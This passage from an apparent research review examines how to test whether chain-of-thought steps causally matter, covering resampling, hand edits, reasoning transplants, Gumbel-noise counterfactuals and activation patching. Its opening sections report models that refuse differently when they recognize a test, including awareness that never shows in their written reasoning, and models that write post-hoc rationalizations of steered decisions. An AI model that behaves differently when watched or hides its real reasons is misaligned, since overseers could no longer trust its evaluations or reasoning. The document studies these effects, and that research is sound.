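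The 4–10% figure can make the effect of an individual remark look too small, because it's a share of the total change across all rollouts, including those that never had a remark. Suppose refusals fall by ten points overall and the missing words account for 7% of that, or 0.7 points. If only 13% of the original rollouts had contained a remark, the whole 0.7 points would come from them, and their refusal rate would fall by about five points. Feng and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper limit, though, because the intervention also weakens awareness that the model doesn't write down.

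In another experiment, models still responded to signs of a test after remarks about testing were gone from their chain of thought. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use Python type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use, then resampled to remove such remarks until they could detect none. Their Nemotron model still used type hints seven percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often.

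Those remaining gaps show that some of the behavior occurred without the written remark, but not how much the remark contributed. They also suggest another reason regeneration failed to steer the Nemotron model, which is that the model could still respond directly to the signs of a test in the prompt.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that what a model writes about testing is also a poor guide to its internal state. In all six open models they studied, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance using internal activations. But the classifier's score correlated only weakly with how clearly the model's output showed awareness of a test, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. A chain of thought that doesn't mention testing may therefore still come from a model that has recognized a test.

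### Where the disagreement could come from

Differences between models are the best-supported explanation. The experiments by Aranguri and Bloom and by Zhuang and Aranguri both used FORTRESS and sampled from just before and just after the remark about testing. The remark mattered in Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3-32B usually wrote it again when sampling started before it. Zhuang and Aranguri infer that the prompt and earlier reasoning had already made Qwen likely to mention testing.

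Models can respond to the same test in opposite ways. Jonnalagadda's instructions told six models that they were being evaluated, that safety researchers would review their answers, and that the answers would be compared with their behavior in ordinary use. On prompts from alignment evaluations, Qwen3-235B refused 5.4 points more often than with neutral instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often. The other four showed no clear change. This experiment changed the instructions, not the chain of thought, but it shows that a result from one model may not hold for another.

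The relationship can also change as a model trains. Bharadwaj and Kirk followed OLMo 3 through its training and compared refusals with and without a remark on the same FORTRESS questions. The gap varied widely between checkpoints. Reinforcement learning seemed to increase it overall, but the trend was noisy. Two studies could therefore disagree because they tested different checkpoints of the same model.

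Results also depend on the choice of prompts. Zhuang and Aranguri picked prompts that often made the model mention testing. The model refused about 46% of the time on these prompts, so its refusal rate had room to rise or fall. A broader benchmark may contain many requests that a model always refuses or always answers. If a remark raises refusals by 15 percentage points on a tenth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, the average increase is only 1.5 points.

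The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Recognizing a test gives a model an obvious reason not to break rules covertly, but no obvious reason to prefer one political opinion. But the wide range of subjects that Knecht and colleagues covered doesn't fully explain their result, because their upper limits on the effect of edits also apply to the safety benchmark.

Edits that sound similar may also have different effects. In Zhuang and Aranguri's experiment, the effect of an inserted remark depended on what the model said was being tested. A generic remark doesn't specify this, and a mixture of specific remarks could hide effects that partly cancel out. The effect of removing a remark also depends on whether the researcher lets the model write it again.

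Finally, some of the positive results could be due to chance. In one of Jonnalagadda's tests, Qwen3-235B answered safety prompts with neutral instructions and with an announcement that it was being evaluated. On 63 prompts, the model mentioned testing only when the evaluation was announced. The announcement raised refusals by 22 points more on those prompts than on prompts where the model never mentioned testing, which suggested that the written remark affected refusals. When Jonnalagadda repeated the test on new prompts, 100 of which showed the same change in whether the model mentioned testing, the difference was −2 points, with an interval from −18 to +14.

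## What can be learned by moving sampled reasoning to another prompt?

In a transplant, researchers take reasoning that a model sampled under one prompt and prefill it under another. This resembles resampling because a model wrote the text, and hand-editing because the experimenter decided where to put it.

Macar and colleagues used transplants to study hints that change a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought. The main question is whether such a hint changes the answer by influencing the reasoning text or affects the answer directly.

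### A hinted chain without its hint

They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The model answered each question 100 times as written and 100 times with a remark that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. The researchers kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they picked out one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following:

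1. Cut the chain after a given sentence.
2. Place the text up to the cut after the same question, without the hint.
3. Sample 100 continuations and count how many end in the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every sentence in the chain.

*Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* (Paul B, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier post on this work, gives an example. Suppose the model chooses the hinted answer 10% of the time with no transplant, and 30% of the time when the first 8 sentences of a 30-sentence chain are transplanted. Those 8 sentences raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

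The hinted answer became more likely as more of the reasoning was transplanted. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model rarely abandoned the biased reasoning immediately, even though the new prompt didn't contain the hint. The hint also seemed to make the model reconsider less often, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. Paul B and colleagues tested whether this loss of error correction could explain the hint's whole effect and found no evidence that it could.

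The rising curve is weaker evidence about the hint than it looks, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model answers B in 30% of chains without a hint and 45% with one. If we take an unhinted chain that ended in B and resample after each sentence, the share of B answers will also climb from 30% to nearly 100%, because the chain eventually states its conclusion. A high final share therefore shows that the text leads to B, but not that the hint caused the model to write that text.

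A random sample of hinted chains, including those that ended in other answers, would give a fairer estimate. In this example, complete transplants would produce B about 45% of the time if the text carried the hint's whole effect, and about 30% if it carried none. Some evidence suggests that the hint shaped the text. Paul B and colleagues compared token probabilities with and without the hint, and found that the sentences that made the hinted answer most likely tended to be the ones the hint had affected most.

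Averaging can also make sudden jumps look gradual if the jumps occur at different points in different chains. Macar and colleagues plotted ten chains individually, and most rose gradually too. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) repeats the procedure on 40 medical chains from the same model and records where each one first brings the hinted answer to 50%.

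### Two routes from hint to answer

Transplanting is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. A hint can affect the answer indirectly, by changing the chain of thought, or directly, because the model still processes the hint when it answers. Researchers separate these effects by changing the prompt while keeping the chain fixed, and changing the chain while keeping the prompt fixed.

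Zaman and Srivastava express this in two formulas. Let q be the plain question and qₕ the hinted one, and let c and cₕ be the chains of thought the model wrote in response to q and qₕ, respectively. Then p(q, c) is the probability of the hinted answer after prompt q and chain c, and the other pairings of prompt and chain are defined the same way.

direct effect = average of p(qₕ, c) − p(q, c)

indirect effect = average of p(q, cₕ) − p(q, c)

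In a hypothetical case, a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with neither the hint nor the hinted chain, 25% with only the hint, 60% with only the hinted chain and 90% with both. The hint's direct effect is 15 points, its indirect effect through the chain is 50, and its total effect is 80. The total is more than the sum of the other two because the hint and the chain reinforce each other.

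With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata revealed the answer, but generally smaller when black squares marked it.

In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the indirect effect of a metadata hint was negative, meaning that the chains written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. This is hard to describe as a bias accumulating through the chain.

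### Nudged or rationalized?

Macar and colleagues call chains of thought that omit an influential hint "nudged reasoning". In their view, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. Paul B and colleagues suggest, for example, that a hint might raise the chance of a supporting sentence from 5% to 10%, in which case the reasoning would be genuine but biased. Macar and colleagues also point out that hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, which would be surprising if models just adopted the hinted answer and then defended it.

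They found a similar pattern in their study of hiring decisions. In a statistical model, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the chains accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black female and White male candidates. That analysis used no resampling, so it doesn't show that the sentences caused the difference.

The rival view is that such reasoning is post hoc. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes on three models' activations just before the chain began. The probes predicted whether a hint would change the answer with an AUC of 65–82%. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

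They also tried to read the hinted option from the activations of Qwen3-8B as it reasoned about MMLU questions. Accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tried to change the early decision in two reasoning models that had to choose whether to call an external tool. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 90%. The researchers then pushed the activations toward the opposite choice, which at the strongest settings changed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. The chain of thought often contained a rationalization of the new choice. When a user asked for a song and the only available tool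 set the volume, one steered model produced reasoning that justified setting the volume to 100.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had similar success with five instruction-tuned models. Their probes predicted the final answer least well on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy most. In a reasoning model, steering seldom changed the answer.

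These results show that the outcome is often predictable before the reasoning starts, but not that it is already settled. When the model is unsure of the answer and the hint is strong, a switch may be likely even if it happens through many biased steps. The steering experiments are also less decisive than they seem, because both groups took the direction from activations before the chain but kept applying it while the model wrote, influencing every step.

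Transplants also can't settle whether the model picks B first and then argues for it, or reaches B through its reasoning. A good argument written to justify B could still lead the same model to B without the hint, and its effect could build gradually as the points accumulated. A model that had already picked B would also be less likely to write "Wait". Transplants do show that the text alone can carry the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found a mixture of direct and indirect effects, which suggests that both accounts are partly right, in proportions that vary with the model and the hint.

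### The same chains in other models

If hinted chains contain plausible arguments, they should also affect models that did not write them. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small replication, moved the 14B model's hinted chains to two smaller models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is related to the 14B model, and Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained differently. As a control, it also moved chains that the 14B model wrote without a hint and that reached the correct answer.

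| Model continuing the chain | Hinted answer, no chain | Hinted answer, full hinted chain | Correct answer, no chain | Correct answer, full correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.3% | 99.3% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% | 92.5% | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.6% | 77.1% | 36.4% | 84.1% |

The correct chains changed the smaller models' answers about as much as the hinted chains did. Transplanted reasoning therefore seems to make a model more likely to reach the same conclusion, whether or not the reasoning came from a hinted prompt. The figures are for complete chains, which may state the answer outright, so some of the effect could come from models copying that answer.

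On 7 of 35 questions, Qwen3-1.7B mostly rejected the hinted chain but followed the correct one, and on 6 it did the reverse. Without any chain, it chose the hinted answer only 1% of the time in the first group and the correct answer only 5% of the time in the second. It apparently rejected conclusions it was already unlikely to reach, rather than detecting bias.

The replication also found that the 47 entries in the original data covered only 38 distinct questions. Duplicates make a sample look larger than it is, but the effect here is too big for them to explain.

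It is hard to tell from such a comparison whether a model responds to the quality of a chain or to its resemblance to the model's own writing. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to separate them, by exchanging chains between an earlier and a later version of one model. Let L(r, s) be the log probability of the correct answer when version r receives a chain from version s. The measure is

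[L(late, late) − L(late, early)] − [L(early, late) − L(early, early)]

The measure is zero if a better chain helps both versions equally, and positive if each version gets an extra benefit from its own chains. The study also looked at ten problems that both versions solved without a chain but on which the early version's chain had ended in a wrong answer. A wrong answer after transplanting one of these chains would be good evidence that the text had misled the model. The study concludes that the reasoning has a clear causal effect on the output.

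### Mismatched reasoning in an agent

Removing a hint changes the prompt only slightly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to the prompt in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each turn, the model received a text map, reasoned, and chose left, right, up or down.

The researchers made 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the prompt from one decision, A, with part of the reasoning from another, B, in which the model had chosen a different move. They kept about the first 10%, 50% or 90% of B's reasoning and made the model choose immediately. At all three lengths, B's move had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for A's move.

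The prompt still had some influence. With 90% of the reasoning in place, the model's top choice matched the reasoning in 98.5% of control pairs, where prompt and reasoning agreed, but in only 68.9% of mismatched pairs.

The result at the 10% cut is harder to explain. In the first tenth of an ordinary chain, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35, but with a transplanted tenth it gave B's move a probability of about 0.60 or more. The choice of pairs may partly explain this. In decisions that ended in "right", the model already leaned strongly toward that move before reasoning, so a set of pairs with many such decisions would produce high early figures.

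The transplanted text may affect the action by supplying false facts, as well as through any decision it contains. All the decisions used the same grid layout, so A and B could differ only in the agent's position, the key and the door. Before the model settled on a move, about two-thirds of its sentences described the surroundings. If B's reasoning places the agent in a different cell, the model may choose a sensible move for that cell.

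The model had to choose immediately, so it could not correct the mismatch in writing. With more time, it might have checked the map and noticed that the position was wrong. Li and Goyal's models, which could keep reasoning after a foreign passage, usually returned to their own problems. Telling Okcu and colleagues' agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

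Even a handwritten sentence had a large effect under these conditions. The researchers inserted a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time when its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases overall. Inserted text can therefore have a strong effect when it names an action and the model has to act at once, whereas the handwritten doubts in the blackmail scenario had a weak effect.

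### How foreign is a transplanted chain?

Chains sampled with a hint are probably still close to on-policy when the hint is removed from the prompt. If a hint doubles the probability of a 25-token sentence, removing the hint adds 0.69 nats of surprise, or less than 0.03 nats per token. Paul B and colleagues expect most of the changes to be about this small, but they haven't tested this systematically. A chain that describes the wrong position on a map is much less likely under its new prompt, because the model would have to misread the map to write it.

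When a chain is this unlikely, a small effect on the answer is as ambiguous as it is after a hand edit, because the model may have corrected the text. A large effect is easier to interpret, because the text changed the answer despite not fitting the prompt. In the grid experiment, the map in the prompt contradicted some of the transplanted reasoning, but the model's answer usually followed the reasoning anyway.

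Researchers could measure the mismatch by computing each chain's token probabilities under both prompts, without generating new text. If the transplants with the largest drop in probability also had the weakest effects, a plausible explanation would be that the model corrects the transplanted text. Researchers could check this by letting the model continue for a few sentences.

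## When does either method show that a step is load-bearing?

A step can look almost irrelevant in one sound experiment and decisive in another, because the experiments give the model different opportunities to recover the step's content.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model reaches the right answer 90% of the time when it continues from just after the line "6 × 15 = 90" in the baker problem. An experimenter can discard everything after the line and then delete the line, replace it with a false one, or keep its content from ever reappearing.

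| What the experimenter does | What the model does next | Correct answers | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the line | Continues from it | 90% | – |
| Deletes the line | Recomputes the product in 80% of rollouts | 78% | 12 points |
| Replaces it with "6 × 15 = 80" | Repairs the error in 70% of rollouts | 63% | 27 points |
| Keeps the product from ever returning | Finishes without it | 30% | 60 points |

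After the deletion, 80 of 100 rollouts recompute the product and succeed 90% of the time, as before, giving 72 correct answers. The other 20 never compute it and succeed 30% of the time, giving six more, for a total of 78. The loss of 12 points is a fifth of the loss in the last row because the product is missing from only a fifth of the rollouts. This loss measures how much accuracy depends on the model writing the product at this point rather than later.

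Deleting the line and letting the model continue is the same operation as resampling from just before it. Counterfactual importance would be between 12 and 60 points. For example, if 50 of the 80 recomputations came in the first new sentence, the filter would drop those rollouts. Of the 50 rollouts left, 30 would recompute the product later, and 33 of the 50 (66%) would be correct, an effect of 24 points.

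After the replacement, the model repairs the error in 70 rollouts, and 63 of those are correct. In the other 30, it subtracts 40 from 80 and gets the wrong answer. The effect is larger than for deletion because the model repairs the error less often than it recomputes a missing product, and because a false product does more harm than a missing one. The 27 points therefore measure the damage from an error at this point rather than the contribution of the true line.

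The last row comes closest to the meaning of "load-bearing" because the content is absent, assuming the experimenter kept the product out without also selecting rollouts that differ in other ways. The remaining 30% includes rollouts that used another route, such as subtracting two trays and ten rolls.

All three figures are correct, so a step's reported effect is hard to interpret unless the report also states how often the content came back. The small effects are also easy to miss, because with 20 rollouts in each condition, the standard error of the difference between 90% and 78% is about 11 points, nearly as large as the effect.

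### Necessity, sufficiency and backup causes

A step is necessary if the answer would have been wrong without it, and sufficient if adding it would have made a wrong answer right. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) gives the usual definitions as probabilities:

probability of necessity = P(y′ without x | x, y)

probability of sufficiency = P(y with x | x′, y′)

Here x means the step is present and x′ means it is absent, while y is a correct answer and y′ is a wrong one. The first formula gives the share of correct answers reached with the step that would have been wrong without it. The second gives the share of wrong answers reached without the step that would have been correct with it.

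Suppose we could run each of 100 rollouts twice with the same random draws, once with the product and once without it. Ninety are right with it and 30 without it. If those 30 are all among the 90, then 60 of the 90 successes needed the product, so the probability of necessity is 67%. But up to ten of the 30 could be wrong with the product. If ten are, then 70 of the 90 successes needed it, or 78%. By the same reasoning, the probability of sufficiency lies between 86% and 100%. Two separate batches of rollouts can't narrow these ranges, because they don't show how each rollout would have turned out in the other condition.

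Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate the sufficiency and necessity of reasoning steps. They count a whole chain as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. They then replace one step, regenerate the rest several times, and require the new text to differ in meaning from the original. The step's score is the share of new chains that a second model rejects, and they delete steps with low scores. With Qwen-2.5-72B, this cut chains for grade-school problems from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it cut chains only from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

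Their formula assumes that the original chain always succeeds. In the baker example, the model fails 10% of the time even with the line, so the line would score 70% although its absence lowers the success rate by only 60 points. A filler sentence at the same point would score about 10% for the same reason.

Deleting or resampling a step gives evidence about whether it is necessary, while inserting the step into a chain of thought that lacks it gives evidence about whether it is sufficient. Replacing a step with a false one also tests sufficiency, but for a different outcome, such as whether "6 × 15 = 80" is enough to produce the answer 40.

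Necessity tests can miss real causes when something else would have produced the same result. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle together, and either one alone would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw.

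If a model writes "6 × 15 = 90" and later checks it with "15 × 6 = 90", either line can supply the product. If it writes the product only once but would recompute it if that line were missing, the recomputation is a backup that never appears in the original chain. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which tests steps by removing them, acknowledges that if a model had several working routes, its reasoning would look decorative.

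Mueller recommends adding components as well as removing them, and sometimes changing several at once. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) builds the first suggestion into a "true-thinking score" for steps:

score = ½ · ( |effect with the other steps intact| + |effect with the other steps disturbed| )

Suppose the baker's chain states the product twice, and accuracy is 90% with either or both lines and 30% with neither. Removing one line has no effect while the other remains, but lowers accuracy by 60 points once the other is gone. Averaging the two effects gives each line a score of 30 points instead of zero. Like KL divergence, this score doesn't distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones, and chance differences can only raise it.

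*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows that testing causes one at a time can badly misrank them when there are backups. It examines components of GPT-2 that copy the right name into a sentence, and backups that take over when researchers disable the main ones. Tested alone, the main components had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the method also accounted for interactions between components, partly by holding others fixed, the figures were 1.16 and 0.60. Repeatedly removing a reasoning step until its content stops reappearing follows the same logic, because it blocks the backup while testing the step.

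### What each result supports

If the answer stays the same after a hand edit, this shows little more than that this edit, at this point, didn't change the answer. The answer may already have been determined by then, or the model may have ignored the new text or corrected it.

A changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one, especially if the experimenter predicted the new answer. If the experimenter changes "6 × 15 = 90" to "6 × 15 = 80" and the model answers 40, as predicted, the model probably uses the 90 when its chain is left alone. If it answers 37, the edit may only have confused it. Even the predicted answer doesn't show that the original line was necessary, since the model might have reached its original answer with no product written down.

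If resampling a step has a larger effect on the answers than chance would produce, the answers depend on whether the model writes that step or a likely alternative. This is better evidence about the model's ordinary behavior than hand-editing provides, because it doesn't depend on how the model treats unfamiliar text. If resampling has no effect, the step was not a turning point, though its content may still have been necessary.

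However, the alternatives usually differ from the original step in several ways. A sentence that omits the product may also begin a new plan or express doubt, so the effect comes from switching whole continuations and can't be attributed to the number 90 alone.

A hand edit can test whether a later step depends on a particular number. Kang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 256 addition problems with three-digit numbers, with every chain of thought in the same format. They changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next number the model wrote reflected the change. For example, if they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", a model that used the edited step would write 641. The model followed the changed digit 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original.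 Resampling could hardly test this, because the model would almost never write "611" there.

Hand edits are also the right tool for studying content that a model never writes unprompted, such as the very low confidence figures that Theron inserted. They suit robustness tests too. If a tool or an attacker could put false text into a chain, the experimenter needs to know how the model handles text it would not have written. These tests measure whether the model repairs the inserted text, which would interfere with a test of the original step.

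### What this particular run would have done

Resampling makes new random choices in every rollout, so it estimates an average over what the model might do from a prefix. It doesn't show how one particular chain would have continued if a single step had been different.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns patterns in what we observe, intervention concerns what happens in general when we change something, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case we have already observed. By this classification, counterfactual importance is an interventional measure despite its name.

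To get a true counterfactual, researchers have to keep the luck of the original run. They can do this by choosing each token with the Gumbel-max method, which separates the model's probabilities from the randomness:

next token = the token v with the highest log p(v) + U(v)

U(v) is a random number drawn separately for each token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With this noise, the model picks each token with probability p(v). If researchers save the values of U, they can change the text, let the model compute new probabilities and reuse the same values.

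Suppose the model gives "So" a probability of 90% and "Wait" 10% after "6 × 15 = 90", but 40% and 60% after "6 × 15 = 80". Here are two runs with invented noise. The last two columns give the winner, with the totals for "So" and "Wait" in that order.

| Run | Noise for "So" | Noise for "Wait" | After the true line | After the false line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | "So" (0.19, −0.50) | "Wait" (−0.62, 1.29) |
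| 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | "So" (1.89, −2.20) | "So" (1.08, −0.41) |

Both runs originally continued with "So". With the false line, the model would have stopped to check in the first run and carried on in the second. Fresh sampling would show only that the model writes "Wait" 60% of the time.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at every token and replay it after an edit. In their illustration, a model writes that its favorite color is blue, "the color of the sea". When they change "blue" to "purple" and replay the saved states, the model adds that purple is the color of lavender. With fresh randomness, it thanks the user for asking. In tests on two models with 8 billion parameters, replies regenerated with the saved states stayed closer to the original than replies with fresh randomness.

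A trivial edit can change how a run ends, even when the sampling noise stays the same. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches an island of treasure and loses everything. They then renamed the captain Maeve and reused the same sampling noise. The story began identically, but Maeve was reunited with her lost love. So if removing a reasoning step changes how one run ends, the change may have little to do with the step's content.

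When nobody saved the noise used to sample a text, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values that would have produced the observed tokens, then reuse those values to sample from a modified model. Many sets of values fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactuals.

The main difficulty is that what would have happened in a given run depends on how the sampling program turns noise into tokens. Two programs can produce every token with the same probability and still imply different answers. According to both papers, experiments on the outputs can't determine which answer is right. If researchers generated the chain with the Gumbel-max method and saved the noise, the replay shows what that program would have done. If the chain came from another program, using the replay means assuming that program turns noise into tokens the way Gumbel-max does.

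In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that shared noise preserves tokens rather than meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes the agent more likely to face the lion, even though its original choice was cautious. They propose inferring the counterfactual from the meaning of the original choice instead.

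Reusing noise from the original run works less well for long chains. Chatzi and colleagues attach noise to token positions, so if a replacement is three tokens longer than the original text, every later token gets noise from a different point in the original chain. Once the two chains differ in wording, reusing the noise from token 300 preserves nothing meaningful about the original run.

Fixed noise wouldn't change the 12, 27 or 60 points in the baker example. Pona and colleagues note that averaging individual counterfactuals over the noise should reproduce the interventional result. Because fixed noise pairs the rollouts, it could narrow the range for the probability of necessity, but the narrower range would hold only under the chosen sampling method. Chatzi and colleagues suggest using their method to measure how much each part of an output matters to its conclusion. The later *Gumbel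 Machine* (2026) uses recorded noise to generate alternative versions of student writing, with a setting for how strongly that noise influences the new version.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also analyzes a single chain, but it holds the written text fixed instead of the noise. In the baker's chain, its method would delete "6 × 15 = 90" and measure how much less likely "90 − 40 = 50" becomes.

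### Causal bypass

All these methods, with or without fixed noise, change text and observe the resulting text. If the answer stays the same after an edit, they can't show whether the model recomputed the missing content internally or never used the written version. Researchers can investigate this by changing the activations at the chain's tokens without changing the words.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. They processed each prompt with and without a chain of thought. They then replaced the activations at the chain's tokens with activations from the run without a chain, and measured how far the log probability of a fixed answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the chain. Their measure is

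CMI = max(0, D_chain − D_control) / (D_chain + D_control)

CMI stands for CoT-mediated influence, and each D term is the drop in log probability, or zero if the probability rose. If replacing the chain's activations lowers the log probability by 3 nats and the control lowers it by 1, the CMI is 0.5. An answer with a CMI near zero is called a causal bypass, meaning the model produced it largely without the chain.

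Both factual questions had a CMI of zero. The three arithmetic problems scored 0.08, 0 and 0.125, and the three logic problems scored 0.37, 0.56 and 0. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern and that chains of thought are often decorative.

Eight prompts and one tiny model are weak evidence for that conclusion. Even with the chain in place, the log probabilities of the fixed answers ranged from −12 to −25. Assuming natural logarithms, the most likely answer had a probability of about five in a million, so the experiment mostly measured changes in the probability of strings that the model would almost never write. The paper's text also gives the highest CMI as 0.375, but its table includes a value of 0.564.

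A CMI of zero doesn't mean that the chain had no effect. If replacing the chain's activations causes a 2-nat drop and the control causes the same drop, the CMI is zero even though both had an effect. Averaging over layers can also hide an effect. Two of the arithmetic problems had low average CMIs but reached the maximum of 1 at certain layers. *Bypassing the Rationale* applies a similar index to several model families, including Phi and larger Qwen models.

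The experiment shows that a model can write fluent reasoning that its answer barely depends on. Neither resampling nor hand-editing would identify such a case with certainty, because both would find no effect, just as they would for a step that the model can easily replace.

### When the test changes the mechanism

Text edits have a more basic problem if Kang and colleagues are right that a step can stop contributing once a researcher changes it. A researcher who saw no effect from the edit would then wrongly conclude that the model never used the original step.

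They tested this on the second of the three partial sums in their addition chains. They recorded attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token, from 20 undisturbed runs on other problems. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed a chain with a changed digit. As a control, they repeated this with patterns from 20 runs that also contained a changed digit.

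| Attention while processing the edited chain | Next number follows the changed digit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from undisturbed runs | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from edited runs | 14.7% |

The control matters because fixing attention is an unusual intervention. If it alone had made the model follow the changed digit, the last row would also have been high. More likely, the model uses the step in ordinary runs and shifts its attention away when the step contains an error. An ordinary text edit would have given 21.1% and made the step look much less important than it was.

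A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues changed the activations for the step, one layer at a time, instead of editing the text. The model mostly followed changes made in layers 5 to 19 and mostly kept the original number when the change was earlier or later. They infer that the early layers check the chain for problems, so the model doesn't detect a change made after those layers.

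The evidence comes mainly from one model on easy sums that it might solve without writing anything down. Most of the other steps showed a weaker pattern. The 73.3% may also differ from the true rate at which the model relies on the step, because fixing attention prevents the model from using any other route. Interventions can also make a cause look stronger than it is. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an internal representation activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

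Resampling should cause less of this disturbance, because the new text rarely contains an error for the model to detect. It can still lead the model to take a different approach, though, and Kang and colleagues tested only edited steps. In their setup, the model sometimes adds the units first instead of the hundreds, so researchers could test this by swapping in that order, which is both correct and on-policy. If errors cause the shift in attention, the attention patterns should then stay close to those of an undisturbed run.
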